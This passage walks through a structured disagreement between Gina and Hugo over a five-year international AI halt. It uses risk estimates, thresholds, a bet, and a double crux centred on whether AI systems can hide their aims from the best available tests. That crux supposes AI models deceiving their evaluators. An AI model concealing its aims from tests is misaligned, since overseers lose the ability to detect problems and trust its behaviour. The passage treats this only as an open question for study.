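Gina then asks Hugo for the weakest policy that he thinks would be enough. He says that present rules are enough, and she says that only a five-year international halt would do. They agree to discuss the halt and estimate the risk with and without it. Gina thinks it would lower the risk from 15% to 5%, and Hugo thinks it would lower it from 1.1% to 0.6%. This is a disagreement in belief, because she expects the halt to cut the risk by 10 percentage points and he expects a cut of half a point.

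Next they agree that the halt would delay new medicines by five years, and ask how large a cut in extinction risk would justify it. Gina says 1 percentage point and Hugo says 5. When Gina asks about an asteroid, Hugo says he would accept the same delay to remove a 1% risk of extinction, so his higher threshold for AI doesn't seem to come from caring less about extinction. He expects governments to use the halt to take permanent control of computing, which Gina hadn't considered. If the halt ended automatically after five years, he would accept it for a cut of 1.5 points, so most of the difference between their thresholds came from his belief about politics.

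They then look for a double crux and settle on whether AI systems can hide their aims from the best available tests. Gina thinks there is an 80% chance that a study due next year will find that they can, and Hugo thinks there is a 10% chance. They each say how large a cut they would expect from the halt after either result:

| | Gina | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Cut if AI systems can hide their aims | 12 points | 4 points |
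| Cut if they can't | 2 points | 0.1 points |
| Smallest cut that would justify the halt | 1 point | 1.5 points |

Gina and Hugo bet $100 at even odds on the study's result, and both expect to be alive to collect. If the study finds that AI systems can hide their aims, both will support the halt. If it finds that they can't, only Gina will. Their disagreement will then be entirely about how much the halt would cut the risk. Gina's estimate is 2 points and Hugo's is 0.1, and each would switch sides if they accepted the other's estimate.

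Finally, Gina asks about the evidence for and against extinction in that case. Hugo thinks good tests, together with a long history of people controlling their inventions, would be strong evidence against it. Gina thinks she would learn little about superintelligence from tests on today's systems, so she would still be mostly ignorant. So they would still disagree about how far evidence from weaker systems applies to much stronger ones, and the study they have bet on can't resolve that.
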